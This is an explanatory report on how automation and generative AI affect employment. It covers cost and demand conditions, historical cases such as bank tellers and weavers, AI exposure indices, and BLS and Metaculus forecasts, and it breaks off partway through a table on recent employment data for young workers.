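A machine that can do part of a job displaces workers only if employers find it worth buying, and only if the remaining work and any extra sales do not keep those workers busy. New inventions also create kinds of work that forecasters could not have listed. Forecasts that rate occupations by their tasks leave out most of this, which helps explain why welders and personal care aides kept finding work.

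### What the machine costs

Suppose ten factory inspectors each earn $50,000 a year and spend a fifth of their time checking photographs of parts for scratches, which costs the factory $100,000 a year. A computer-vision system can do the task but costs $150,000 a year, so it isn't worth buying. If a supplier sold the same system to a hundred factories, each might pay only a few thousand dollars, and the inspectors' work would be at risk even though the technology hadn't improved.

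Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues made this kind of calculation for 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026). They surveyed 3,778 workers and specialists about how accurate the work has to be, and ran experiments to estimate what each gain in accuracy costs. For firms that build their own systems, automation was worth its cost for only about 11 percent of the pay that goes to these tasks. Going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost many times more than reaching good accuracy, so a firm often does best to automate part of a task and keep people for the rest.

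The 11 percent share rises sharply if one supplier can serve the whole economy, so it is a poor guide to language models, which most firms buy ready-made. But the cost argument still suggests who is at risk first. Li and colleagues expect early adoption in large firms and standardised tasks, so two people with the same job title can face different risks if one works for a bigger employer.

Even a much cheaper machine can take decades to spread. In *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, Oks (2026) reports that a cash machine handled a transaction for 27 cents and a human teller for $1.07. The United States had 31 cash machines per million people in 1975 and 1,135 in 2000. When Citibank installed them in 1977, most customers at one branch in Queens preferred to queue for a teller. Office computers also spread slowly. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang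 (2026) cite government surveys showing that 25 percent of employed Americans used a computer at work in 1984, seven years after the first mass-market PCs, and 56 percent did in 2003.

### When lower prices bring back the jobs

If a machine makes a product cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that employment rises. The condition for this follows from four steps:

1. Employment is output multiplied by the labour needed per unit. If labour per unit falls by a share g and output stays the same, employment falls by g.
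2. If labour makes up a share s of the cost of each unit, the cost falls by s × g.
3. If sellers pass the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by the same share.
4. If customers buy ε percent more for every 1 percent off the price, output grows by about ε × s × g.

Adding the effects of steps 1 and 4 gives

change in employment ≈ εsg − g = g(εs − 1)

so employment rises only if ε is greater than 1/s.

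If a machine saves 30 percent of the labour in a product whose cost is 60 percent labour, the price falls by 18 percent. If the price elasticity of demand, ε, is 1, employment changes by about 0.3 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.12, a fall of 12 percent. If ε is 2, it changes by about 0.3 × (1.2 − 1) = 0.06, a rise of 6 percent. Employment stays the same when ε is about 1.7. These figures are approximate because the changes are large. If ε is the same at every price, the exact results are a fall of 15 percent and a rise of 4 percent.

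The formula assumes that the machine costs nothing, that wages and other costs stay the same, that competition forces sellers to pass on the saving, and that customers respond only to the price. Relaxing one of these assumptions can reverse the answer. If the machine costs half of what it saves, the price falls by only 9 percent, and employment falls by about 12 percent even when ε is 2.

Who loses work depends heavily on labour's share of the cost. If typists' pay is 3 percent of a law firm's costs, cheaper typing hardly changes the price of legal advice, and the price elasticity of demand for that advice, ε, would have to be more than 33 for new clients to bring back the typists' jobs. The lawyers might ask for more typing once it is cheap, as Hunt and Hunt expected they would by requesting extra drafts, but that demand arises inside the firm and isn't reflected in any market price.

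Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, reports that power looms removed 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of factory weavers rose. Output must therefore have grown more than fiftyfold. Lower prices were a large part of the reason, though a growing population would have bought more cloth anyway. Once most people own plenty of clothes, however, another price cut sells little more, and a similar machine will start to remove jobs.

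### Bank tellers before and after 2010

Bank tellers are the most popular modern example of rising demand. Cash machines took over their most common tasks, and the average number of tellers needed to run an urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Bessen explains that this made branches cheaper to run, so competing banks opened more of them. The number of urban branches rose by 43 percent, and total teller jobs did not fall.

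With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, and 43 percent more branches, urban branches would have ended up with about 7 percent fewer tellers in total (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). The extra branches therefore made up for most of the loss in cities, and other growth must account for the rest. Cheaper branches were only part of the reason for the expansion. Deregulation also allowed banks to open more of them, as the economist David Autor notes in a passage that Oks quotes.

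Bessen's article appeared in 2015, when the number of tellers was already falling. BLS projections were late to reflect the change. The table's 2016 count is calculated from the size of the decline BLS projected for the following decade.

| Period | Tellers at the start | BLS projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–16 | 608,000 | 689,000 (up 13 percent) | About 504,000 (down 17 percent) |
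| 2016–26 | About 504,000 | About 462,000 (down 8 percent) | 339,200 by 2025 (down 33 percent) |
| 2025–35 | 339,200 | 294,500 (down 13 percent) | |

The first projection, in the *Tellers* entry of an old edition of the agency's career handbook, relied on the new branches banks were opening in grocery stores and shopping malls. The entry also warned correctly, but without giving a date, that electronic banking would reduce the need for tellers "in the long run".

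Oks argues that the smartphone displaced bank tellers, as the cash machine had not, because customers who can deposit a cheque with their phone have little reason to visit a branch. The number of commercial bank branches per person has fallen by nearly 30 percent since its peak in 2009, and Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. This evidence mostly shows that branches closed as smartphones spread, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* (2026) gives much the same explanation. The Bureau also expects better cash machines and video links to reduce the number of tellers in the remaining branches.

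The demand condition needs another term to cover this:

change in employment ≈ g(εs − 1) + d

where d is any change in demand that doesn't come from the price. Cash machines reduced the labour needed per branch, while phones reduced the demand for branches. A forecaster who had known g, s and ε exactly in 2006 would still have missed the decline. A list of the tasks that cash machines could do would have flagged tellers as exposed in both 1980 and 2010, but their number held up for the first thirty years and fell sharply in the next fifteen.

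### What happens to the rest of the job

As tellers spent less time counting cash, banks had them get to know customers and sell loans and credit cards, which made the remaining part of the job more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) offers a theory of when this happens. It builds on the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In such a model, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the whole product.

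A small example shows the effect. Suppose a worker has three tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it. The work is then worth

1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27

Now a machine takes over one task and does it exactly as well as the worker did. The worker can spend half the day on each of the other two, and the work is worth

1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12

which is 2.25 times as much. If the tasks were independent, saving a third of the day would have let the worker produce only 1.5 times as much.

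The next task also becomes harder to automate. In this example, the first machine is worth using if its quality is above about 0.15, but a second has to reach 0.25 because the worker now does the remaining tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job, and that exposure ratings that add up tasks overstate displacement when the tasks depend on each other.

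Higher income per worker does not guarantee that everyone keeps a job. If each lawyer's work becomes worth 2.25 times as much and clients want only 1.5 times as much, law firms need a third fewer lawyers. *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans, 2026) therefore lists how demand will respond among six questions to ask before turning an exposure rating into a forecast. Another is whether employers will change which tasks make up the job. If software reads scans, a hospital might have radiologists both advise other doctors and supervise the software, or it might give the supervision to a separate specialist. A radiologist who is good at only one of these tasks would do well under one arrangement and badly under the other.

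The order of tasks may also matter. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find that AI tends to carry out neighbouring steps in a process. Jobs use it less when the steps that suit AI are scattered among steps that don't, so two jobs with the same exposure rating can be automated to different degrees.

### Two kinds of clerk

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, ask whether the automated tasks were the difficult part of the job or the easy part. They compare two occupations whose routine tasks computers took over:

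| | 1980 | 2018 | Change (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32 |
| Accounting clerks, hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39 |
| Inventory clerks, number | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175 |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13 |

For accounting clerks, computers mostly took over simple bookkeeping and left the problem-solving. Fewer people could do the job, and their pay rose. For inventory clerks, computers took over the more expert work, such as checking prices, and left counting and stocking shelves. More people qualified, so employment rose and pay fell.

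Both changes could have other explanations. Autor and Thompson assume in their model that demand responds strongly to price, but acknowledge that accounting clerks might have become so productive that employers needed fewer of them. Inventory clerks probably also benefited from the growth of warehouses for online shopping. The timing of the decline in bookkeeping is also unclear. The counts used earlier for 1980 and 2002 show a slight increase, although they come from different surveys.

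But the pattern holds more widely. Autor and Thompson compared the task descriptions of 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018, and rated how much expertise each task required by how rare its words are in ordinary English and how specific they are to one field. In occupations whose remaining work came to require more expertise, pay tended to rise and employment to fall relative to other occupations. The reverse was true where the remaining work came to require less.

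This makes it harder to list who will lose. In an occupation like inventory clerking, the number of jobs grows and entrants find it easier to get in, but incumbents may see the value of their experience fall. A forecast of job numbers alone would therefore misjudge inventory clerks' prospects. In an occupation like accounting clerking, incumbents who can do the harder work gain, while people who would once have started with simple bookkeeping lose that route into the occupation.

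### New kinds of work

In a 2019 article, Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish two effects of technology on the demand for workers. Machines take over existing tasks (the displacement effect), and technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). Exposure ratings cover only existing tasks, so they can capture at most the displacement effect.

In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues measured new tasks with an index of about 30,000 occupational titles, which the US Census Bureau uses to sort the job titles people write on their forms. The bureau adds new titles at each census. It added "Technician, fingernail" in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. By comparing editions of the index, they estimate that most current American employment is in specialties introduced after 1940. Esposito and Zhang put the share at roughly 60 percent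 of employment in 2018, and 74 percent among professionals.

A new job title does not always mean a new kind of job. An electrician who installs solar panels uses mostly old skills, and the index also changes when officials reorganise it. Much of the work counted as new is also now quite old. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a more recent paper by the same economists, estimates that only 18 percent of American workers in 2011–23 held jobs introduced since 1970.

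Displaced workers could not always move easily into the new work. From 1940 to 1980, much of it was in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations. Since 1980, it has been mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. A typist who lost her job in 1990 was therefore less likely to find a new kind of job at similar pay than one who lost hers in 1950.

Autor and colleagues studied where new work comes from by matching the text of American patents from 1920 to 2018 to occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers do (for mail handlers, an automatic mail-processing machine). They counted it as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation provides (for nail technicians, a method of strengthening fingernails). Occupations with more augmentation patents gained more new job titles and more jobs. Automation patents did not predict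 new titles, and employment fell in occupations where they were common.

The two kinds of patent tended to affect the same occupations. Heavy patenting in a field therefore does not show whether its workers will gain or lose, and a rating that treats every useful application as a threat will count some gains as losses.

### Losses first, new jobs later

New jobs also tend to appear more slowly than old ones disappear. Esposito and Zhang argue that a firm with customers can adopt a cheaper method straight away, while a new product has to be developed and sold before anyone hires staff for it. Both work at the AI company micro1, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University. micro1 has an interest in the idea that AI creates work, and their paper counts paid work training AI models among the new kinds of job.

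Their historical evidence comes from Census records of American firms. Between 1982 and 1998, newly founded firms added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost almost a million. This comparison proves little by itself, because a firm in its first year can only add jobs. But many of the jobs lasted, and by 1998 firms founded since 1978 provided 42 percent of payroll employment.

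Esposito and Zhang then compared 84 industries with different exposure to automation patents. By 1982, industries with exposure one standard deviation above average had lost about 5 percentage points more of their 1978 employment at older firms than average industries had. Their newer firms had added less than 1 point more. By 1998 the extra loss had grown to about 9 points and the extra gain to about 6. The early loss is fairly well established, though a recession was hitting many of the same industries. Both 1998 estimates are too uncertain to rule out zero, so a sequence of losses and then recovery is plausible but not proved.

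They also simulated an AI improvement in a model economy. If the whole improvement arrives at once, paid working hours fall by 4.6 percent and recover after about three years. If it arrives gradually over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23 percent and recover around year seven. These results depend on how people respond to being richer. If they choose much more leisure, hours do not recover from the sudden improvement within 25 years.

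Official statistics can overstate job losses because founders and contractors may work for years before they appear on a payroll. When Esposito and Zhang delayed the recording of new work by an average of one to three years, the small dip in the seven-year case looked like a fall of 0.6 to 1 percent. A follow-up study soon after a technology arrives may count the people who lost work at established firms and miss those who gained it elsewhere. Statistics can also understate losses. Rising demand for calls hid telephone operators' losses from the national totals for decades.

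### What a forecaster could measure

Forecasters can measure some of these things in advance, by comparing the price of a machine with the wages it would save and by looking up labour's share of costs. Hunt and Hunt's robot forecast, which took costs into account, was much more accurate than forecasts based only on what robots could do.

The response of demand is harder to predict. Economists can estimate ε from past price changes, but those are usually small, and an estimate based on a 5 percent price cut is of little use for predicting a change as large as the one in cloth. Outside changes, such as the effect of phones on bank branches, are even harder to predict.

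The expertise needed for each task is also visible beforehand in job descriptions. But Autor and Thompson knew which tasks had disappeared by 2018, whereas a forecaster in 1977 would have had to guess. Records seldom show how far the tasks depend on each other. Gans suggests measuring how workers divide their time between tasks, and how well they do the remaining ones, before and after a new tool arrives.

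New work is partly predictable. Autor and colleagues found that major inventions could be used to predict, two decades ahead, which occupations would receive more augmentation patents and so more new job titles. They also found that changes in the age of the population helped create new work in personal services. A forecaster in 2013 could not have listed the new titles, but population tables already showed how many Americans would be old in 2018, which was a reason to expect more jobs for personal care aides, whatever the Oxford ratings implied.

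## Whom do current forecasts expect generative AI to affect, and do they agree?

Most current measures point to desk workers, such as programmers, customer service staff, data entry clerks and financial analysts. The measures agree fairly well about which broad kinds of work generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, code or images) could affect. They agree less about single occupations, and hardly at all about how many workers count as exposed.

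Most of these measures are not forecasts of job loss. Few organisations publish expected job numbers that take AI into account. Two that do, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the forecasting website Metaculus, disagree about whether the number of software developers will rise or fall.

### How a task becomes a score

Many recent measures build on *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues scored the tasks in O*NET, the database that Frey and Osborne had used. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the weighted average of its tasks' scores.

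A score of 1 is a modest claim because the worker may still do half of the work, whereas participants in Frey and Osborne's workshop considered whether a machine could do all of an occupation's tasks.

Massenkoff and McCrory wanted to know which of these tasks people already give to AI. They used records of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and calculated what they call observed exposure:

1. They matched work-related conversations with Claude, and requests that other software sends to it, to O*NET tasks. A task with fewer than 100 matches scores 0.
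2. A task that Eloundou and colleagues had rated 0 also scores 0.
3. Each remaining task scores 1 if Claude carries it out, 0.5 if Claude only helps a person do it, and something in between for a mixture.
4. They averaged the scores over each occupation's tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

A hypothetical clerk in a doctor's office has only four tasks. The time shares and most of the ratings are made up, but Anthropic cites one of the tasks, authorising drug refills. Eloundou and colleagues rated it 1, and Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

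| Task | Share of time | 2023 rating | Observed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 (Claude helps) |
| Entering patients' data | 0.2 | 0.5 (needs extra software) | 1 (Claude does it) |
| Authorising drug refills | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Receiving patients | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

By the 2023 ratings, the clerk's exposure is

0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.60

and by observed use it is

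0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35

Data entry adds more to the observed score than to the 2023 score because Massenkoff and McCrory use the 2023 rating only to decide whether a task can count.

The two measures also differ widely for real occupations. According to the 2023 ratings, language models could speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical work, but observed exposure is only 33 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that the limits of the models, legal rules, missing software and the need for human checks all hold use back. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts helping with a task as half, so a score of 33 percent could mean that Claude does a third of the work by itself or that it helps with two-thirds of it. The records also cover only Claude, so they miss programmers' use of competing products.

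Microsoft researchers built a similar measure from conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, *Working with AI*, 2025). They matched the conversations to broader work activities that many occupations share. According to BLS, their measure also accounts for how often the AI succeeded and whether it helped with at least a moderate part of the activity. Neither company's measure directly records the user's occupation, so an accountant who asks Claude to write a short program may raise the score for programmers.

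### Who is on the lists

Computer programming is the most exposed occupation by Anthropic's measure, at 75 percent. Customer service representatives come second, and data entry keyers score 67 percent. About 30 percent of American workers score zero, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and bartenders.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with those whose exposure score was zero, using survey data from just before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The exposed workers earned 47 percent more on average, and 17.4 percent of them had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5 percent of the zero-exposure group. They were also 16 percentage points more likely to be women.

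The finding about pay and education is fairly robust. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, found the same pattern in Britain, where graduates rank about 25 percentile points higher for exposure than people who stopped at secondary school. The finding about women is less robust, since the average woman and the average man in Britain are almost equally exposed. Across rich countries, however, an International Labour Organization study put 8.5 percent of women's jobs and 3.9 percent of men's in its highest exposure category. Both results can be true, because women could be over-represented in the most exposed clerical jobs without being more exposed on average.

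The exposure ratings of the 2010s were higher for worse-paid people. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) correlates seven measures of exposure with occupations' typical wages. A positive number in the table means that better-paid occupations are rated as more exposed.

| How the measure rates occupations | Correlation with wages | Examples from its five most exposed |
|---|---|---|
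| Workshop labels and a statistical model (Frey and Osborne) | −0.56 | Telemarketers, data entry keyers |
| Crowd ratings of tasks suited to machine learning (2018) | −0.07 | Concierges, mechanical drafters |
| Similarity between AI patents and tasks (2020) | 0.27 | Physicists, water treatment operators |
| Survey linking AI applications to human abilities | 0.54 | Actuaries, genetic counsellors |
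| Time saved by a language model (Eloundou and colleagues) | 0.42 | Interpreters, writers |
| Language-model ratings of an international task list (2023) | 0.28 | Data entry keyers, typists |
| Patents matched to tasks by a language model (2024) | 0.18 | Sound technicians, air traffic controllers |

The change from negative to positive came about because Frey and Osborne thought creative work and dealing with people would be hard for machines, but language models can write. In the British study, writing and reading long documents were among the four most exposed of 44 kinds of task, and all nine AI models that rated the tasks ranked physical strength and stamina last.

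Frey and Osborne's ratings were highest for office and repair work. Office clerks still rank as exposed in more recent measures, but many manual workers rank lower and professionals rank higher. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues average all the measures, the most exposed broad groups are business and finance, computing, sales, and office support.

But the seven lists of the five most exposed occupations contain 34 different occupations, and only data entry keyers appear on more than one list. Comparing only the top five is a harsh test of agreement, since several measures give many occupations nearly the same top score and the order among them means little. Still, a worker who looked up the "most exposed jobs" in 2025 would have got a different answer from each study.

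### What happens when another model does the rating

Some of this disagreement is expected, because a patent and a survey measure different things. Henseke and colleagues removed that source of disagreement by giving nine AI models, from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company behind GLM, the same instructions and the same 1,100 combinations of a task and an occupational group. They then weighted the answers by how important British workers had said each task was in their jobs.

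The nine models ranked the work similarly, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Two models that agree this closely would put a piece of work in the same half of their rankings about 77 to 87 percent of the time, by the formula used earlier for BLS projections. But the share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on the model.

The counts vary so much more than the rankings partly because some models give higher scores overall, with averages ranging from 0.29 to 0.46. If many jobs score just below the 0.5 cut-off, a model that scores every job slightly higher puts them all above it without changing their order. Frey and Osborne's 47 percent was sensitive to its cut-off for a similar reason.

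Changing the instructions has much the same effect. Henseke and colleagues counted a task as exposed if AI could save a quarter of the time it takes. When they required half, as Eloundou and colleagues had, the share of jobs with exposure scores above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 percent, but the ranking barely changed.

They also found that running the same model again changed the ranking little. Switching from one Google model to a later one changed it as much as switching to another company's model, so the results of a study that uses one model depend partly on that model's version. Averaging all nine models gives a much more stable ranking.

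A stable ranking can still be wrong, because all nine models probably learned from many of the same articles about which jobs AI threatens and could share a mistake that averaging would not remove. Henseke and colleagues acknowledge this, so they checked the ranking against workers' own reports. When they compared a worker who uses AI on the job with one who doesn't, the index ranked the AI user higher about 72 percent of the time. This is useful evidence about who uses AI, but it doesn't show who will lose work to it.

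### How much should unbuilt software count?

The 2023 method gives a task 0.5 if a language model would need extra software, and this may be its most consequential choice. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the results with other weights. They also had seven newer models rate each task after reading news and research about it, built a new index from those ratings, and adjusted it towards observed use of Claude. The table shows how many American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5.

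| Weight on tasks that need extra software | 2023 ratings (millions of workers) | New index (millions of workers) | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 8.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 16.8 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 30.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 38.0 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 45.0 | 0.92 |

The 2023 ratings put anywhere from about 4 to 57 percent of workers in highly exposed occupations, depending on the weight given to tasks that need extra software. The doctor's clerk, who scored 0.60 with a weight of 0.5, scores exactly 0.50 with a weight of 0 and drops out of the count. GPT-4 classified 41 percent of all tasks as needing extra software, so lowering the weight to 0 removes millions of workers from the count.

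The ranking is also less secure because the 0.92 correlation between the two indices depends on counting software that doesn't exist yet. Without that software, the correlation falls to 0.54, so the indices disagree about many occupations.

Mouchel and colleagues call the weight a judgement about what an index is for, which no data can settle. That seems right for an index of what AI can do today. In a forecast, however, the weight is a guess about how soon companies will build the software and how widely others will adopt it, and later events can prove it wrong. Early forecasters of the electric motor's effects faced the same difficulty.

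The old and new indices have a rank correlation of 0.92, but some occupations' scores differ greatly between them. At the usual weight of 0.5, the new index cut the score for court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21 and for general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. It raised paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. Someone choosing between paralegal work and court reporting would reach opposite conclusions depending on which index they used.

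It is hard to say which index is right. The new one matches occupational use of Claude a little better, but Mouchel and colleagues had adjusted it towards that use, and a version without the adjustment did about as well as the 2023 ratings. The adjustment also favours occupations with many Claude users, which raises the relative exposure of well-paid work.

Anthropic's measure is not independent of the 2023 ratings either, since it gives a zero to every task that Eloundou and colleagues rated zero. This rule excludes little of the observed use, because about 97 percent of the Claude use that Massenkoff and McCrory observed was on tasks rated 0.5 or 1, which make up about 55 percent of all tasks. The old ratings therefore identified much of the work for which people don't use Claude, but they were nearly useless for predicting which of the feasible tasks people would use it for. Given one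 feasible task with observed use and one without, they identified the one with use only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 64 to 67 percent for the newer ratings.

In August 2026, BLS published exposure categories based only on ranks, which avoids the argument over totals. The agency ranked occupations on each of five measures, including those of Eloundou and colleagues, Anthropic and Microsoft. For each occupation, it took the median rank on the three measures of what AI could do and the average rank on the two measures of observed use. It then sorted the occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure.

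This makes the result less dependent on any one study, but "very high" means only high compared with other occupations, and some occupations would rank at the top even if AI could do hardly anything. The three measures of what AI could do describe the AI of mid-2023 or earlier, so in that respect the categories were already three years out of date when they appeared.

### From exposure to job numbers

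BLS does make forecasts, and it treats AI as one influence on them among many. Its analysts read the research on exposure to decide which occupations to examine, and then ask whether AI will reduce the number of workers or whether demand will make up for it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) explains some of the decisions behind the projections for 2023–33, when the agency expected total employment to grow by 4 percent:

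| Occupation | Projected growth, 2023–33 (percent) | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 17.9 | AI suits the work, but demand for software will grow |
| Personal financial advisers | 17.1 | Older clients prefer a human adviser |
| Lawyers | 5.2 | Clients want advice from a person, and someone has to check AI's output |
| Paralegals | 1.2 | AI speeds up document review |
| Insurance claims adjusters | −4.4 | AI can estimate damage from photographs |
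| Car damage appraisers | −9.2 | The same software works for cars |

AI can speed up work in all of these occupations, but their projections range from rapid growth to decline. The difference comes mostly from the agency's views on demand, which an exposure score leaves out. Those views may be right, but they are the hardest part of a forecast to check in advance, as the bank teller case showed.

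The agency supports its caution with two earlier cases. In the 2010s it decided not to lower its projections for truck drivers in response to self-driving vehicles, and the number of drivers kept growing. In the mid-2000s it did lower its projection for people who developed photographs, because digital cameras were already replacing film. The agency was right about the direction and the cause, but it projected a fall of 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014, and the number actually fell by 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800.

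The BLS's projections are only weakly related to exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory found that each extra 10 percentage points of observed exposure went with 0.6 points less projected growth for 2024–34. At that rate, an occupation as exposed as programming would be projected to grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than one with no exposure. The 2023 ratings alone had no such relationship with the projections. Massenkoff and McCrory regard the weak link as some support for their measure, but that support is not entirely independent because BLS analysts also consult exposure research.

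For 2025–35, BLS has concentrated its AI-related changes in computing, media and design, legal services, and business, sales and office work. But some of the steepest declines it projects are in occupations that earlier technology had already shrunk. TechInformed lists word processors and typists (down 34 percent), telephone operators (nearly 28 percent) and data entry keyers (26 percent). A forecaster could have included the first two without considering generative AI.

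### What a crowd of forecasters expects

Metaculus collects predictions from anyone who signs up, and from five professionals it chose for their past accuracy, and combines them into a single forecast. For its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, it asked how the number of people in 15 occupational groups would change from 2025. On 5 December 2026 the forecasts for 2035 included:

| Group | Middle forecast (percent) | Middle half of the range (percent) |
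|---|---|---|
| Software developers | −10.4 | −31.8 to 4.9 |
| Financial specialists | −9.7 | −26.8 to 3.6 |
| Sales representatives (services) | −8.8 | −27.2 to 3.1 |
| Designers | −7.9 | −25.7 to 6.2 |
| Labourers and movers | −6.5 | −22.6 to 6.5 |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −5.2 | −19.0 to 7.8 |
| School teachers | −3.3 | −13.1 to 4.3 |
| Physicians | 4.0 | −5.1 to 13.3 |
| Registered nurses | 11.8 | 1.4 to 28.7 |
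| All workers | −2.2 | −11.3 to 4.5 |

The four largest expected falls are all in desk jobs, which is consistent with the exposure measures. But Metaculus chose some of the groups because researchers had rated them as exposed, and its forecasters can read the same studies, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

Exposure ratings and the Metaculus forecasts disagree about teachers and warehouse workers. Teachers have high exposure ratings, but the forecasters expect only a small decline in their employment because parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers have low ratings because their work is physical and measures built around language models leave out robots, but the forecasters expect robots to take over some of that work by 2035.

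BLS projected that employment of software developers would grow 17.9 percent from 2023 to 2033, while Metaculus forecasters expect it to fall about 10 percent from 2025 to 2035. The periods and data differ, and BLS used information available in June 2024, so some of the gap may come from the two and a half years of AI progress since then. But BLS and the forecasters also disagree about whether cheaper output will bring in enough new customers, which was the question that mattered for weavers and bank tellers.

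The Metaculus forecasters are far from certain. They give developers more than a one-in-four chance of growth by 2035, and for 14 of the 15 groups, all except nurses, the middle half of the forecast range includes both growth and decline. Only 45 to 61 people had answered each 2035 question, and Metaculus acknowledges that its good record comes mostly from questions about the nearer future. But unlike Frey and Osborne, it fixed the dates and the official survey that will settle each question.

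The middle forecast on Metaculus is that total employment will fall 2.2 percent by 2035. If AI stopped improving on standard tests, the middle forecast is that employment would rise 0.7 percent instead.

The forecasters also expect the remaining developers' median hourly wage to rise by about 10 percent by 2035 in the middle forecast, compared with 3 percent for all employees. Accounting clerks also ended up with fewer jobs at higher pay after computers took over simple bookkeeping. The forecasters expect new graduates to do worse, with an unemployment rate of 7.9 percent in 2027 and 10.5 percent in 2035. An exposure rating cannot capture this difference, because it gives the same score to an experienced developer and to someone applying for a first job.

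## What has happened so far to the workers rated most exposed to generative AI?

Most workers in the occupations rated most exposed to generative AI still have their jobs. Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have found no clear fall in total employment in these occupations and no general rise in unemployment among the people who work in them. But fewer people in their twenties now work there, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. Economists disagree about how large this decline is and how much of it AI caused.

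### Payroll records up to June 2026

The largest estimate comes from data held by ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms with more than 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of ADP's clients. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 exposure ratings and tracked employment in each group from November 2022.

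Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The shortfall compared with keeping pace is therefore

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.19

or 19 percent. The same calculation gave 15 percent with data up to July 2025. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent over the same period. Because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, their losses hardly affect the totals. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed group and 6 percent overall.

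The gap comes from hiring. Young workers have been leaving their jobs less often since 2022, and departures slowed at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. The loss fell on people trying to enter these occupations, as it did at the telephone exchange that stopped taking trainees.

The ADP clients in the sample are larger than the average US firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. For 2022 to 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the employment gap between the most and least exposed fifths in the payroll data with the gap in the American Community Survey, a large household survey run by the Census Bureau. The gap was 13 percentage points in the payroll data and 2 points in the survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), attributes the discrepancy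 mainly to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to the Census Bureau's revised population weights.

The 19 percent is also a raw figure, not adjusted for changes in each firm's overall hiring. Earlier versions of the study led with adjusted estimates, first 13 percent and then 16 percent. After the researchers improved their data, the adjusted estimates still pointed the same way but depended more on the method of calculation.

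### The same question in a national survey

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, also looked for the pattern in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 60,000 American households used to calculate the official unemployment rate. They had three AI models rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do at four stages, from the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT to the AI agents of early 2026. The average rating rose from 12 to 45 out of 100.

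They then compared employment in the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026 to see whether occupations whose ratings rose more had lost workers relative to others whose staff had a similar mix of age, education, sex, race and region. The table gives the difference for each extra standard deviation of exposure, about 12 points, which is roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computing job. Differences are in log points, which are close to percentages for changes of this size.

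| Group | Change in number of workers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | −1.9 | 1.5 |
| Under 30 | −8.2 | 1.9 |
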